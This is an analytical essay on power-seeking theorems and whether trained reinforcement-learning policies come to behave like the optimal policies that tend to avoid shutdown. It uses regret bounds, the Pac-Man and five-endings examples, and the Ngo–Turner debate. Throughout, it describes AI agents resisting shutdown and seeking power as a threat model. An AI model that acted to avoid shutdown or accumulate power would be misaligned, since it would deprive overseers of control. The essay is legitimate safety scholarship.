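# Whether more capable AI training brings policies closer to the optimal policies of power-seeking theorems

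## What the theorems prove about optimal policies, and the step to trained ones

Power-seeking theorems describe what an ideal decision-maker would do across a large range of possible goals. They show that, in certain simplified environments, the best course of action for most goals keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. They matter to AI safety because they make precise an older conjecture, instrumental convergence, that almost any final goal gives a highly intelligent machine reason to survive and gather resources. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued for the conjecture in prose. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that its proponents were attributing human drives to machines that need not have them.

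The best-known theorems describe optimal behaviour, which training rarely produces outside toy problems. Their relevance to real AI systems therefore depends on a further claim, that systems act more like ideal decision-makers as they become more capable. Stating that claim carefully requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback.

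### Policies, rewards and optimality

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

A reward function assigns a number to each state. As the agent moves through the environment it collects these numbers, and their total is its return. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount rate, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. An agent that earns one point at every step forever has a return of 2 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and a return of 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Near 1, the distant future counts almost fully. In symbols,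 the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$ is

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible return for a given reward function and environment. This return is the optimal value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. A policy's regret is the optimal value minus the policy's return, so an optimal policy has zero regret.

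In the theorems, the reward function defines which policies are optimal, whereas in training it supplies a signal that a learning procedure uses to update the policy. Much of the later dispute comes from treating these two roles as the same. The definitions don't guarantee that training on a reward function will produce a policy that is optimal for it.

### POWER, orbits and "most reward functions"

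Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper whose conference version dates from 2021, gave the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. They started from a philosophical idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent there could do by one reward function. Averaging over many reward functions measures how well it could do by many. They made two repairs to this average: they subtracted the reward for the current state, over which the agent has no control, and they rescaled the result so that it does not blow up as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The quantity that remains is POWER:

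$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the reward functions come.

Their running example is small enough to check by hand. An agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent receives the same reward at every step, and the average of one draw is 1/2, so shutdown has POWER 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The average of the larger of two draws is 2/3, so a state there has POWER 2/3. In the left-hand room one of the two states pushes the agent out after every visit, so the agent can collect that state's reward only every other step. The other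 state in that room has POWER between 1/2 and 2/3, at about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

These figures depend on the distribution, though. If every reward function under consideration pays only for being in shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER of all. To get a result that does not hang on one choice of distribution, Turner and colleagues introduced orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained from it by permuting which states get which rewards. The list of numbers stays the same and only their placement changes. (Distributions over reward functions have orbits too, and a single reward function is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one member.)

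"Most reward functions" then has an exact meaning. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as whether going right is optimal and whether going left is optimal. The first is at least as great as the second for most reward functions when, for every $R$,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R): f_1(R') > f_2(R')\} \;\geq\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R): f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}.$$

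In each orbit, at least as many reward functions favor the first option as favor the alternative. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since a tie is enough. But it holds for every orbit, so it applies whichever reward function one starts from.

The paper proves that if the futures available from one state contain a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. It also proves a similar result for actions. Suppose an agent can go left or right and cannot reach either side by another route. If the futures on the right contain a copy of those on the left, then going right is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate.

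The shutdown result concerns agents that maximize average reward in the long run, which is the case $\gamma = 1$. This average depends only on the state where the agent ends up staying or the loop it ends up repeating, not on rewards along the way. Suppose the agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever. Then, for any one of them, it is average-optimal under most reward functions to end up somewhere else. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid a terminal shutdown state, because an agent that enters it can never leave. They may still pass through states that the agent can leave. For example, a robot may cross the middle of a room, and the theorem implies only that it tends not to stay there forever.

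### Pac-Man with three endings

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. He dies at once if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that, instead of the game's usual score, the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments.

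| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two assignments make death best and four make survival best. The proof of the general theorem is an abstract version of this table. If death is best under an assignment, swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and Pac-Man has to survive to get it. Different starting assignments lead to different results after the swap, so assignments that favour survival can never be in the minority. Swapping with the apple gives a second set of assignments that favour survival, so the ratio here is two to one. With a thousand distinct endings on the survival side and no ties, only one assignment in 1,001 would make death best.

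No fear of death enters the argument. It rests on survival leading to more endings than death does.

### Limits that apply even to optimal policies

An action that leads to more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal, so the theorems are not true by definition. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Turner gave an informal example in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds power, but for nearly every destination, the best plan is to skip it and go there directly.

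The results also depend on how the modeller defines the states. Filan asked what happens if Pac-Man shows the same "game over" screen however the game ends. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then need not particularly tend to stay alive, because every path leads to the same final state. He agreed that this made such extremely far-sighted agents a poor model of how a smart agent would play, and suggested looking instead at agents with a discount rate that is high but below 1.

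In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad takes a related point much further by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states. Once inside, the agent can move freely but can never leave, and every state there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. A defender of the theorems can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to neutralise the threat. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but notes that it gives up the counting argument on which the shutdown result depends.

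He also objects that facts about permuted rewards reveal little about any given agent, because the agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that counting the reward functions in an orbit weights them equally, although designers are more likely to write down some than others and usually try to write down a good one. They answered that it may still be hard to pick one that does not reward bad forms of power-seeking.

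Thorstad's objections weaken the inference from how many reward functions favor power-seeking to how likely a future AI system is to seek power, though they don't challenge the proofs themselves. They would apply even if training produced perfectly optimal policies. Whether greater capability makes the theorems relevant is therefore a separate question, and answering yes would not resolve the objections.

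### The missing step

The 2021 paper discusses trained systems only briefly. Turner and colleagues write that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They add that the field of reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality. Although their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, they write that "we expect the key conclusions to generalize."

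That last remark is an expectation, not a theorem, and no proof in the paper is about a learned policy. The sentence before it describes what a research community is trying to do, which is weaker evidence than a result. The paper closes with a warning that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the AXRP interview, Turner said that the paper by itself should not greatly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it deals with optimal policies and full observability. An appendix begins to address bounded agents by defining a version of POWER for an agent that cannot find the best policy, but the shutdown theorem does not carry over to that version.

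It helps to look at where exactly the proof uses optimality. The swap in the Pac-Man table works because an optimal policy follows the reward wherever it goes. Move the 10 from death to the cherry, and the optimal policy moves with it, however hard the cherry is to reach. A trained policy need not do this. If the learning procedure never came across the cherry, moving the reward there changes nothing about what the system learned. Carrying the theorem over to trained systems means replacing "the policy that is optimal for this reward" with "the policy that training on this reward produces", and then showing that the second responds to the swap as the first does. (Turner and Tadepalli later isolated this property and named it retargetability.)

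Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the assumption behind the theorems as being that an agent "is maximizing or has been trained to maximize" a discounted sum of rewards. The whole difficulty sits in that "or". The two halves would come to the same thing only if training reliably produced maximisers of the quantity used in training. Tarsney's own framework drops rewards and MDPs in favour of decision trees and goals over final outcomes. It still assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so it widens the range of goals without supplying the link to trained systems. (His verdict on power as a convergent goal is mixed: he finds some truth in the idea but limited predictive use, except for agents with a good shot at near-absolute power.)

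"Closer to optimal" can mean that a policy earns nearly as much return as the best policy, or that it makes the same choices. Training directly optimizes return, while the theorems are about choices, such as whether Pac-Man goes left into the ghost. A policy could have very low regret across the situations it usually encounters and still differ from the optimal policy in a rare situation where shutdown is an option.

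### Two positions on trained systems

The gap-closing claim is that trained policies behave more like optimal policies as capability rises, so power-seeking theorems describe them better. Turner and colleagues held a cautious form of this claim in 2021, and Turner and Tadepalli put it more strongly in 2022. They argued that current agents pose no such danger only because they cannot yet learn the long action sequences needed to resist their designers. They thought their results suggested that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once reinforcement learning becomes good enough. In his 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner similarly reasoned that a superhuman system optimising a specified or learned objective would prepare for attempts to switch it off, because most objectives score plans that avoid shutdown more highly.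 He has since moved away from this position. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the theorems in support of the worry that many goals give a system reason to seek power, and adds that later work extends them to a class of suboptimal policies and to agents with goals of their own.

The reinforcement-history view is that a trained policy is a set of context-dependent habits strengthened by past rewards, not an approximation to an optimal policy. Its best-known statement is also Turner's, in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a robot is rewarded for picking up rubbish, he argues, the reward strengthens whatever computations were active when it arrived, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it away. In his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." He thinks it is usually inappropriate to read the reward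 as a description of what the robot will value, namely a tidy room. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else, and that reward is not best understood as a ranking of outcomes. If he is right, the policy that would be optimal for the training reward is the wrong place to start when predicting the robot's behaviour, and a proof about what that policy would do at a shutdown switch does not apply to the robot without separate argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the theorems for part of its case, cites Turner's argument as a general caution against inferring from optimal policies to trained ones, and treats it as an open empirical question whether frontier systems represent shutdown internally as a cost.

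Turner and Tadepalli's paper contains both positions, which are less opposed than they look. In the main text, they argue that better reinforcement learning will bring power-seeking. In a footnote, they warn that reward shapes how a network generalises but does not ensure that it will optimise reward outside its training situations. They reconcile the two with what they openly label speculation: a very capable agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and different reward settings would instil different goals. Power-seeking can then follow from whatever goals the system learned, even though reward is not the target. Accepting only that reward is not the target leaves this possibility open, but accepting the reinforcement-history view in full means rejecting, or at least doubting, that the agent pursues a goal across all situations.

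### Two kinds of capability and two optima

"Capability" can refer to a training procedure or to the system it produces. A more capable procedure finds high-return policies for a wider range of reward functions and environments, while a more capable system does better on difficult tasks. The two usually increase together, but they don't have to. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an adventure game that rewards the agent only for remaining in the opening position. Any reasonable procedure will train an agent that stands still, even a procedure that would train an agent to win if the reward were moved to the end of the game. Conversely, engineers could build a superb player of one game with a method that works for nothing else.

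A trained system might also be close to optimal for either the reward function used in training or a learned goal, meaning an objective represented inside the system, which may differ from that reward. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to pursue the keys as well. In an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. It did badly by the training reward but may have done rather well at collecting keys.

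Power-seeking theorems could in principle apply to a policy that is optimal for the training reward or to one that is optimal for a goal the agent learned. *The Veto Variable* reports that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took the second approach in 2023, arguing formally that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result doesn't require the agent to care about the training reward, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and acts on it competently. A defender of the reinforcement-history view would dispute that assumption.

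Anyone citing evidence that capability is closing the gap has to specify which capability and which optimum they mean. Better training procedures mainly bring policies closer to the optimum for the training reward, because they are designed to lower regret on that reward. A trained system that gets better at planning may come closer to the best policy for its learned goal, which can move it further from the training optimum. For example, if an agent rewarded for opening chests has learned to collect keys, becoming better at collecting them won't make it open more chests in a room full of keys.

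## What closeness to the optimum guarantees about behaviour

A policy with nearly optimal return can still choose differently from an optimal policy, but only within limits. Every inferior choice lowers return, so a policy that often makes large mistakes cannot have low regret. A standard result in reinforcement learning bounds how often a policy with a given regret can take a given bad action. This bound shows how far high return alone can support the gap-closing claim.

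### From regret to single choices

The argument starts from the performance difference lemma, which breaks the difference in return between two policies down into the individual choices that produce it. Kakade and Langford (2002) used the lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to explain how good a policy their learning method finds. The steps below follow the proof in Sun (2021), *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, which holds for any two policies. Here the two are the trained policy $\pi$ and an optimal policy.

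Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on. The return lost by that action is

$$D(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

The loss is never negative, because no first action followed by optimal behaviour can beat behaving optimally throughout. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

Now start the trained policy in state $s_0$. Its regret there has two parts. The first action may be inferior, which costs $D(s_0,a_0)$ even if everything afterwards goes perfectly. The policy then arrives in a new state $s_1$, and from there it falls short by whatever its regret is at $s_1$, discounted by one step:

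$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(s_0,a_0)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1)\right].$$

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later, so it splits in the same way, and so does the remainder at $s_2$ and at every later step. In the end only the losses remain. Writing $E$ for the regret,

$$E = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_s m(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,D(s,a),$$

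where $m(s)$ is the policy's expected discounted visits to $s$, meaning the average number of times it passes through that state, with later visits counting for less.

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any one state $s$ and any inferior action $a$, therefore, $m(s) \times \pi(a \mid s) \times D(s,a)$ is at most $E$, and

$$\pi(a \mid s) \leq \frac{E}{m(s)\,D(s,a)}.$$

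A policy with regret $E$ can make one large mistake or many small ones, but the losses from its mistakes must add up to $E$.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy came about or whether it has a goal. The inequality holds for a set of habits with low regret just as it does for a planner, so someone who holds the reinforcement-history view has to accept it too. It limits how often a low-regret policy takes the worse action, which is accepting shutdown if the reward favours staying on, and resisting shutdown if the designers reward compliance enough.

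### Common and rare shutdown choices

Suppose there is no discounting, the best possible policy earns 100 points per episode and the trained policy earns 99, so $E = 1$. At some point the agent can accept shutdown, which earns 50 points less than carrying on. If this choice comes up once in every episode, then $m = 1$ and the policy accepts shutdown with probability at most $1/(1 \times 50)$, or 2%, so its nearly optimal return guarantees nearly optimal behaviour at this choice.

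If the choice comes up in only one episode in 1,000, $m$ falls to 0.001 and the bound becomes $1/(0.001 \times 50) = 20$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The policy could accept shutdown every time and lose an average of 0.05 points per episode, a twentieth of the regret it already has. The bound limits behaviour only when $E$ is below 0.05. To bring the limit back to 2%, $E$ has to fall to 0.001, which means earning 99.999% of the optimal return.

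| How often the choice arises | Regret | Upper limit on accepting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 1 | 2% |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 1 | None |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 0.05 | None |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 0.001 | 2% |

Near-optimal return constrains a policy's behaviour only in situations that are common and where a wrong choice greatly reduces return. Whether shutdown decisions are common in training depends on how developers train the system, and the power-seeking theorems have no bearing on it.

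The theorems also give little information about how much return a policy loses by giving up power. In the Pac-Man table, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, survival beats death by 5 or 10 points in each of the four assignments that favour it. If the 5 becomes 9.9, the theorem's count is still four to two, because it depends only on which ending ranks first. But in two of those four assignments, death now has a utility of 9.9 and the better fruit has 10, so a policy with a regret of 0.1 can run into the ghost in every game. In the other two, death has a utility of 0, and the same regret limits the policy to dying in 1% of games. So a nearly optimal policy, unlike an optimal one, can ignore differences in return that are no larger than its regret.

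No robot or chatbot meets exactly the same situation twice, so $m$ is close to zero for any exact state of the real world. Grouping similar states solves this problem. Let $M$ be the total expected visits to all states in which accepting shutdown lowers expected return by at least $D$. The same sum shows that the policy accepts shutdown on at most a fraction $E/(M \times D)$ of those visits. This limit is an average over the group, so a limit of 2% allows a policy that refuses shutdown in ordinary cases and always accepts it in one distinctive type of case that makes up 2% of the visits.

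A policy can also match the optimal one in almost every state and still earn much less return. For example, if it differed only at the shutdown choice and chose wrongly there in every episode, it would lose half the available return.

### States that training never reaches

When a policy never visits a state, $m$ is zero and the state drops out of the sum. Two policies that agree in every state they visit in training therefore have the same training return, even if they differ completely elsewhere, and this holds at zero regret too. Turner and colleagues require an average-optimal policy to do as well as possible from every state, so a policy that earns the maximum from its usual starting point may still not be optimal in the sense the theorems use. If such a policy first faces a shutdown choice after deployment, its maximal training return does not limit what it does. Its choice depends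 on how its learned behaviour carries over to new situations.

Regret is also hard to measure. It compares the policy with an optimum that is usually unknown, while a learner can see only whether changing its actions in the states it visits brings improvement. A learner can therefore have high regret and see no way to improve, as in one of Kakade and Langford's examples. An agent starts at the left end of a row of states, with the goal at the right end. Two of its three actions move it left and one moves it right. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of how to improve is zero, just as it would be if no improvement were possible.

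Their other example has only two states. At first the policy spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As training strengthens the tendency to stay in the first state, visits to the second become rarer, which slows learning there. Training itself therefore shrinks $m$. The share of time in the second state drops as low as one part in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. They wrote that the return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even when the agent needs that improvement to do well.

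The cause is that a learner evaluates possible improvements at the states its current policy visits, while its shortfall from the optimum depends on the states an optimal policy would visit. Kakade and Langford proved that if no change of policy offers an average improvement of more than $\varepsilon$ over the states the agent currently visits, the shortfall can still be as large as $\varepsilon$ times a mismatch factor, divided by $1-\gamma$ on their scale for returns. This factor, which has no upper limit, is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often the current policy does.

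Their remedy was to restart the agent from a broad spread of states instead of always from the same one. A developer could do the same for shutdown by starting many episodes as someone reaches for the switch. That would raise $m$ from 0.001 to about 1 and make the bound informative again, provided the developer measures regret on those episodes. The policy would then stay close to whatever choice the reward favours there, which the developer would presumably set to be compliance. So the training that would do most to make a policy behave optimally at a shutdown switch also gives designers an unusually good opportunity to decide what optimal behaviour is.

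### Why a weaker agent can prefer the other branch

The regret bound treats an imperfect agent as an optimal one with errors added. Sometimes an imperfect agent differs from an optimal one more systematically, because an agent that knows less about its environment has different options worth keeping open. Turner and colleagues raised this in an appendix to the 2021 paper. They noted that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

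The formal example has five endings. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. On the right, one action leads to ending 3, another leads to ending 4, and the rest lead to ending 5. The number of actions is a one followed by ten billion zeros, so an agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly not find endings 3 or 4 in any reasonable period, though it will soon find endings 1, 2 and 5.

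To describe such an agent, the paper replaces the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. POWER then becomes the average return this agent would actually get. Suppose each ending's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about long-run average reward, so only the ending counts. POWER at the starting state then takes three values, one for each of three stages of learning.

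| What the agent knows | What it can secure | Suboptimal POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | One random draw | 1/2 |
| How to reach endings 1, 2 and 5 | The best of three draws | 3/4 |
| How to reach all five endings | The best of five draws | 5/6 |

The agent gains power as it learns, even though the environment doesn't change, and the branch with more POWER switches from the left to the right. On the left, both the partly informed agent and the fully informed, optimal one can get the better of two endings, worth 2/3 on average. On the right, the optimal agent can get the best of three endings, worth 3/4 on average, but the partly informed agent can get only ending 5, worth 1/2 on average.

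The partly informed agent knows three of the five endings, two of them on the left, and goes left for two-thirds of reward functions. The optimal agent knows all five and goes right for three-fifths of them. The weaker agent's average return is 3/4, which is 90% of the optimal agent's 5/6. Even so, the two agents take opposite branches for 4 in 15 reward functions. This happens whenever the best ending is one of the two hidden from the weaker agent and the best ending it knows about is on the left.

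The gap does eventually close here, since an agent that learned about all five endings would behave optimally. But the agent doesn't approach optimal behaviour steadily. The random agent goes left half the time. Learning about three endings raises that to two-thirds, further from the optimal two-fifths, and the trend reverses only when the agent discovers the hidden endings. Someone who extrapolated from the agent's improvement between the first two stages would predict the wrong branch.

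How much this matters for shutdown depends on how easily a system can find the benefits of staying on. In Pac-Man, the fruit is easy to find, so even a modest player can benefit from staying alive. If a system could benefit from escaping human control only through long sequences of actions that it had no hope of working out, escaping would be worth little to it, however much it would be worth to an optimal system.

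### Tendencies in the limit and after finite time

Turner and Tadepalli suggested a more general way to extend the argument from optimal policies to policies that fall short of optimal. Many procedures approach an optimal policy if they run for long enough. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the states that could come next. Since optimal policies tend to seek power, one would expect the policy from a very nearly finished procedure to do the same.

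Let $p_t$ give the probability of each kind of outcome after a decision procedure has run for $t$ steps. Suppose that, for every setting of the reward, $p_t$ converges to a limit $p$ as $t$ grows, and that $p$ favours one set of outcomes for most settings in every orbit. They conjectured that, under what they expected to be "rather mild conditions", there is some finite time after which $p_t$ also favours that set for most settings. They added that random starting values in the table would make no difference in the limit, so a tendency towards power would still emerge after finite time. They left proving the conjecture to future work.

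Training can converge to the optimum for every fixed list of utilities even though no single training time is enough for all of them. For example, a Pac-Man player with $t$ steps of training might run into the ghost unless one of two fruits is better than death by more than $1/t$. Apart from exact ties, this player eventually chooses the best ending for any fixed utilities, so it converges to the optimum. But suppose the utilities are 10, 9.999 and 0, assigned to the three endings in each of the six possible ways. After 100 steps the player ignores differences smaller than 0.01, so it chooses death whenever death is worth 10 or 9.999. That is four of the six assignments, whereas an optimal player chooses death in only two. A little over 1,000 steps is enough to correct this, but utilities that are closer together take longer, and there is no limit to how close they can be.

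One can repair the conjecture by requiring a minimum gap between the best options, or by letting the time depend on the reward function. Both repairs bring back the quantity $D$ from the regret bound, and they seem reasonable for shutdown if shutdown forfeits a lot. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the procedure converges to the optimum. Value iteration converges because it has a separate entry for every state. Modern systems use neural networks, which have to cover an enormous number of states with far fewer adjustable numbers. Turner and Tadepalli have other arguments for trained networks, which rely on retargetability instead of convergence.

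### The argument between Ngo and Turner

Turner and Richard Ngo, later the lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, debated the missing convergence guarantee, among other points, in a long online argument. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. He said a highly intelligent planner that has no goals yet will probably develop such goals if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised neural network will probably settle quickly into some mediocre behaviour and never acquire the concept of a goal. Turner agreed that the agent's development mattered, and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies.

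Ngo then said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal human, judged by reproductive fitness, would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, but knowing this doesn't help predict what actual humans do.

Turner disagreed. He argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe along realistic training paths should have a strong explanation for why. Optimal behaviour is also easier to theorise about than nearly optimal behaviour, so it makes sense to start there. He admitted that the proofs he had in mind were for algorithms that keep a table entry for each state, and that nobody uses those for serious tasks.

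Ngo thought that admission conceded most of the argument. He said that almost none of the interesting theoretical results for tabular methods carry over to neural networks, so almost no interesting agents are guaranteed to converge. He added that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. He also thought one could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing the optimal policy. He knew next to nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

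Turner compared himself to a physicist who explains how a spherical cow rolls downhill and is told that real cows aren't spheres. He argued for starting with the simple case and then asking which differences are important enough to model. Ngo answered that some simplifications leave people understanding less than they did before. He said Turner had in effect given the cow infinite mass, so the model actually predicted that it would collapse into a black hole and swallow the hill. Ngo called an optimal table of actions a "cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task, and said the two look alike only in very simple cases. He made the same complaint about AIXI, a theoretical agent that relies on unlimited brute-force search, and about Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a vast table.

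Turner's most persuasive reply was that we can rule out some actions by a strong agent even when we can't predict which action it will take. He had no idea how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him deliver checkmate in two moves. He agreed that some arguments from optimality are bad. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed a certain convoluted series of actions, an optimal agent with almost any goal would perform it, but no real agent would ever find it. He thought shutdown was different because humans can already see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, and an agent more capable than us will not miss a better policy that we can see.

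The regret bound supports Turner in one respect, because it rules out inferior actions without describing the optimal policy. The complexity of the real-world optimum is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss the whole approach. His distinction between the godlike powers and the off switch also matches the five-endings example, where the weaker agent acts sensibly on the endings it knows and can't act on the hidden ones. However, Turner shows only that a capable agent would know that shutdown reduces some reward, and he assumes that it would have a motive to avoid shutdown. Kasparov avoids checkmate because he is trying to win. Similarly, knowing that shutdown would reduce a reward affects an agent's behaviour only if its choices depend on that reward or on something else that shutdown would spoil.

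Ngo's last objections were that instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, and that the range of goals an agent might learn is very different from the range of possible reward functions. He suggested that training may be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for consequences. The rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important but considered it a separate concern. He restated his own claim more narrowly, saying that the theorems help us understand what a superintelligent system won't do, assuming no gap between the reward and what training produces.

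His published work, including his 2022 dissertation, kept using the broader version for some time. He later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been very right that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his own work far less impactful. He still believed that the theorems offer interesting insight into goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, but not into the optimal policy for a reward function.

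The arguments against the gap-closing claim are the ones Ngo gave, not the fact that one of the theorems' authors changed his mind. Ngo's last argument is the strongest: an agent that earns high reward by following rules would be a direct counterexample to the claim that high reward brings power-seeking. The regret bound doesn't exclude such an agent, as long as its rules fail only in rare situations or lose little reward when they fail. The lack of convergence proofs is a weaker argument because it shows only that nobody can guarantee that training will approach the optimum, and many methods work well without a proof.

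### The best program for a given machine

If Ngo was right that perfect optimality is the wrong ideal, capable systems may instead approach bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian proposed long before the dispute in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argued that artificial intelligence had relied on an ideal of perfect rationality that no real system can meet, and that this had opened a wide gap between theory and practice. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one that its particular machine can run in its particular environment.

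An optimal policy, as ordinarily defined, takes the best action in every state, regardless of how much computation time finding it needs. Bounded optimality accounts for that time. A program that finds a decent move in time may beat one that finds the perfect move too late, and the faster program is then the optimal one for that machine.

On this account, each machine has its own best program, and a larger machine may have a very different one, so more capable systems do not all approach the same optimum. The five-endings example shows how this could affect power-seeking. Picking out one action among so many generally takes about ten billion digits, and a machine that cannot store that many cannot aim for endings 3 or 4. Even its best possible program therefore goes left for two-thirds of reward functions. Further training on that machine would not change this, although a much bigger machine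 might. A counting argument for bounded-optimal agents would have to count only the endings that some program on the machine can reliably reach, whereas the current theorems count every ending.

A trained policy's regret is the gap between the unconstrained optimum and the best program the machine can run, plus the gap between that program and the one training found. Suppose the best program earns 97 points where perfect behaviour would earn 100. Even flawless training then leaves a regret of 3. For a shutdown choice that arises once in 1,000 episodes with 50 points at stake, the bound on the probability of a suboptimal choice is 60, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

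The derivation fails if we measure regret against the best feasible program instead, so that change does not avoid the problem. The derivation relied on no action ever beating the optimal one, which made every term in the sum zero or positive. A trained policy can beat the best feasible program in some states while doing worse overall. Its gains in those states would offset losses elsewhere, so total regret could be small even with large and frequent departures at the shutdown switch.

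Bounded optimality is still an ideal, and it doesn't settle the dispute between the two positions on trained systems. Russell and Subramanian asked which program a designer should want, while the reinforcement-history view is about which program training tends to produce. Ngo's randomly initialised network gets stuck in mediocre behaviour, so it is neither optimal nor boundedly optimal.

### When more power is within reach

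So far we have fixed the stakes of the shutdown choice at 50 points. In reality they depend on what an agent could do if it were not shut down, and Tarsney gives a reason to think this matters a good deal. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options so as to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, because different kinds of agent want different kinds of power.

A case with four possible outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.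 We can't say which option confers more power, in the sense that matters for prediction, without some idea of which kind of agent is more likely.

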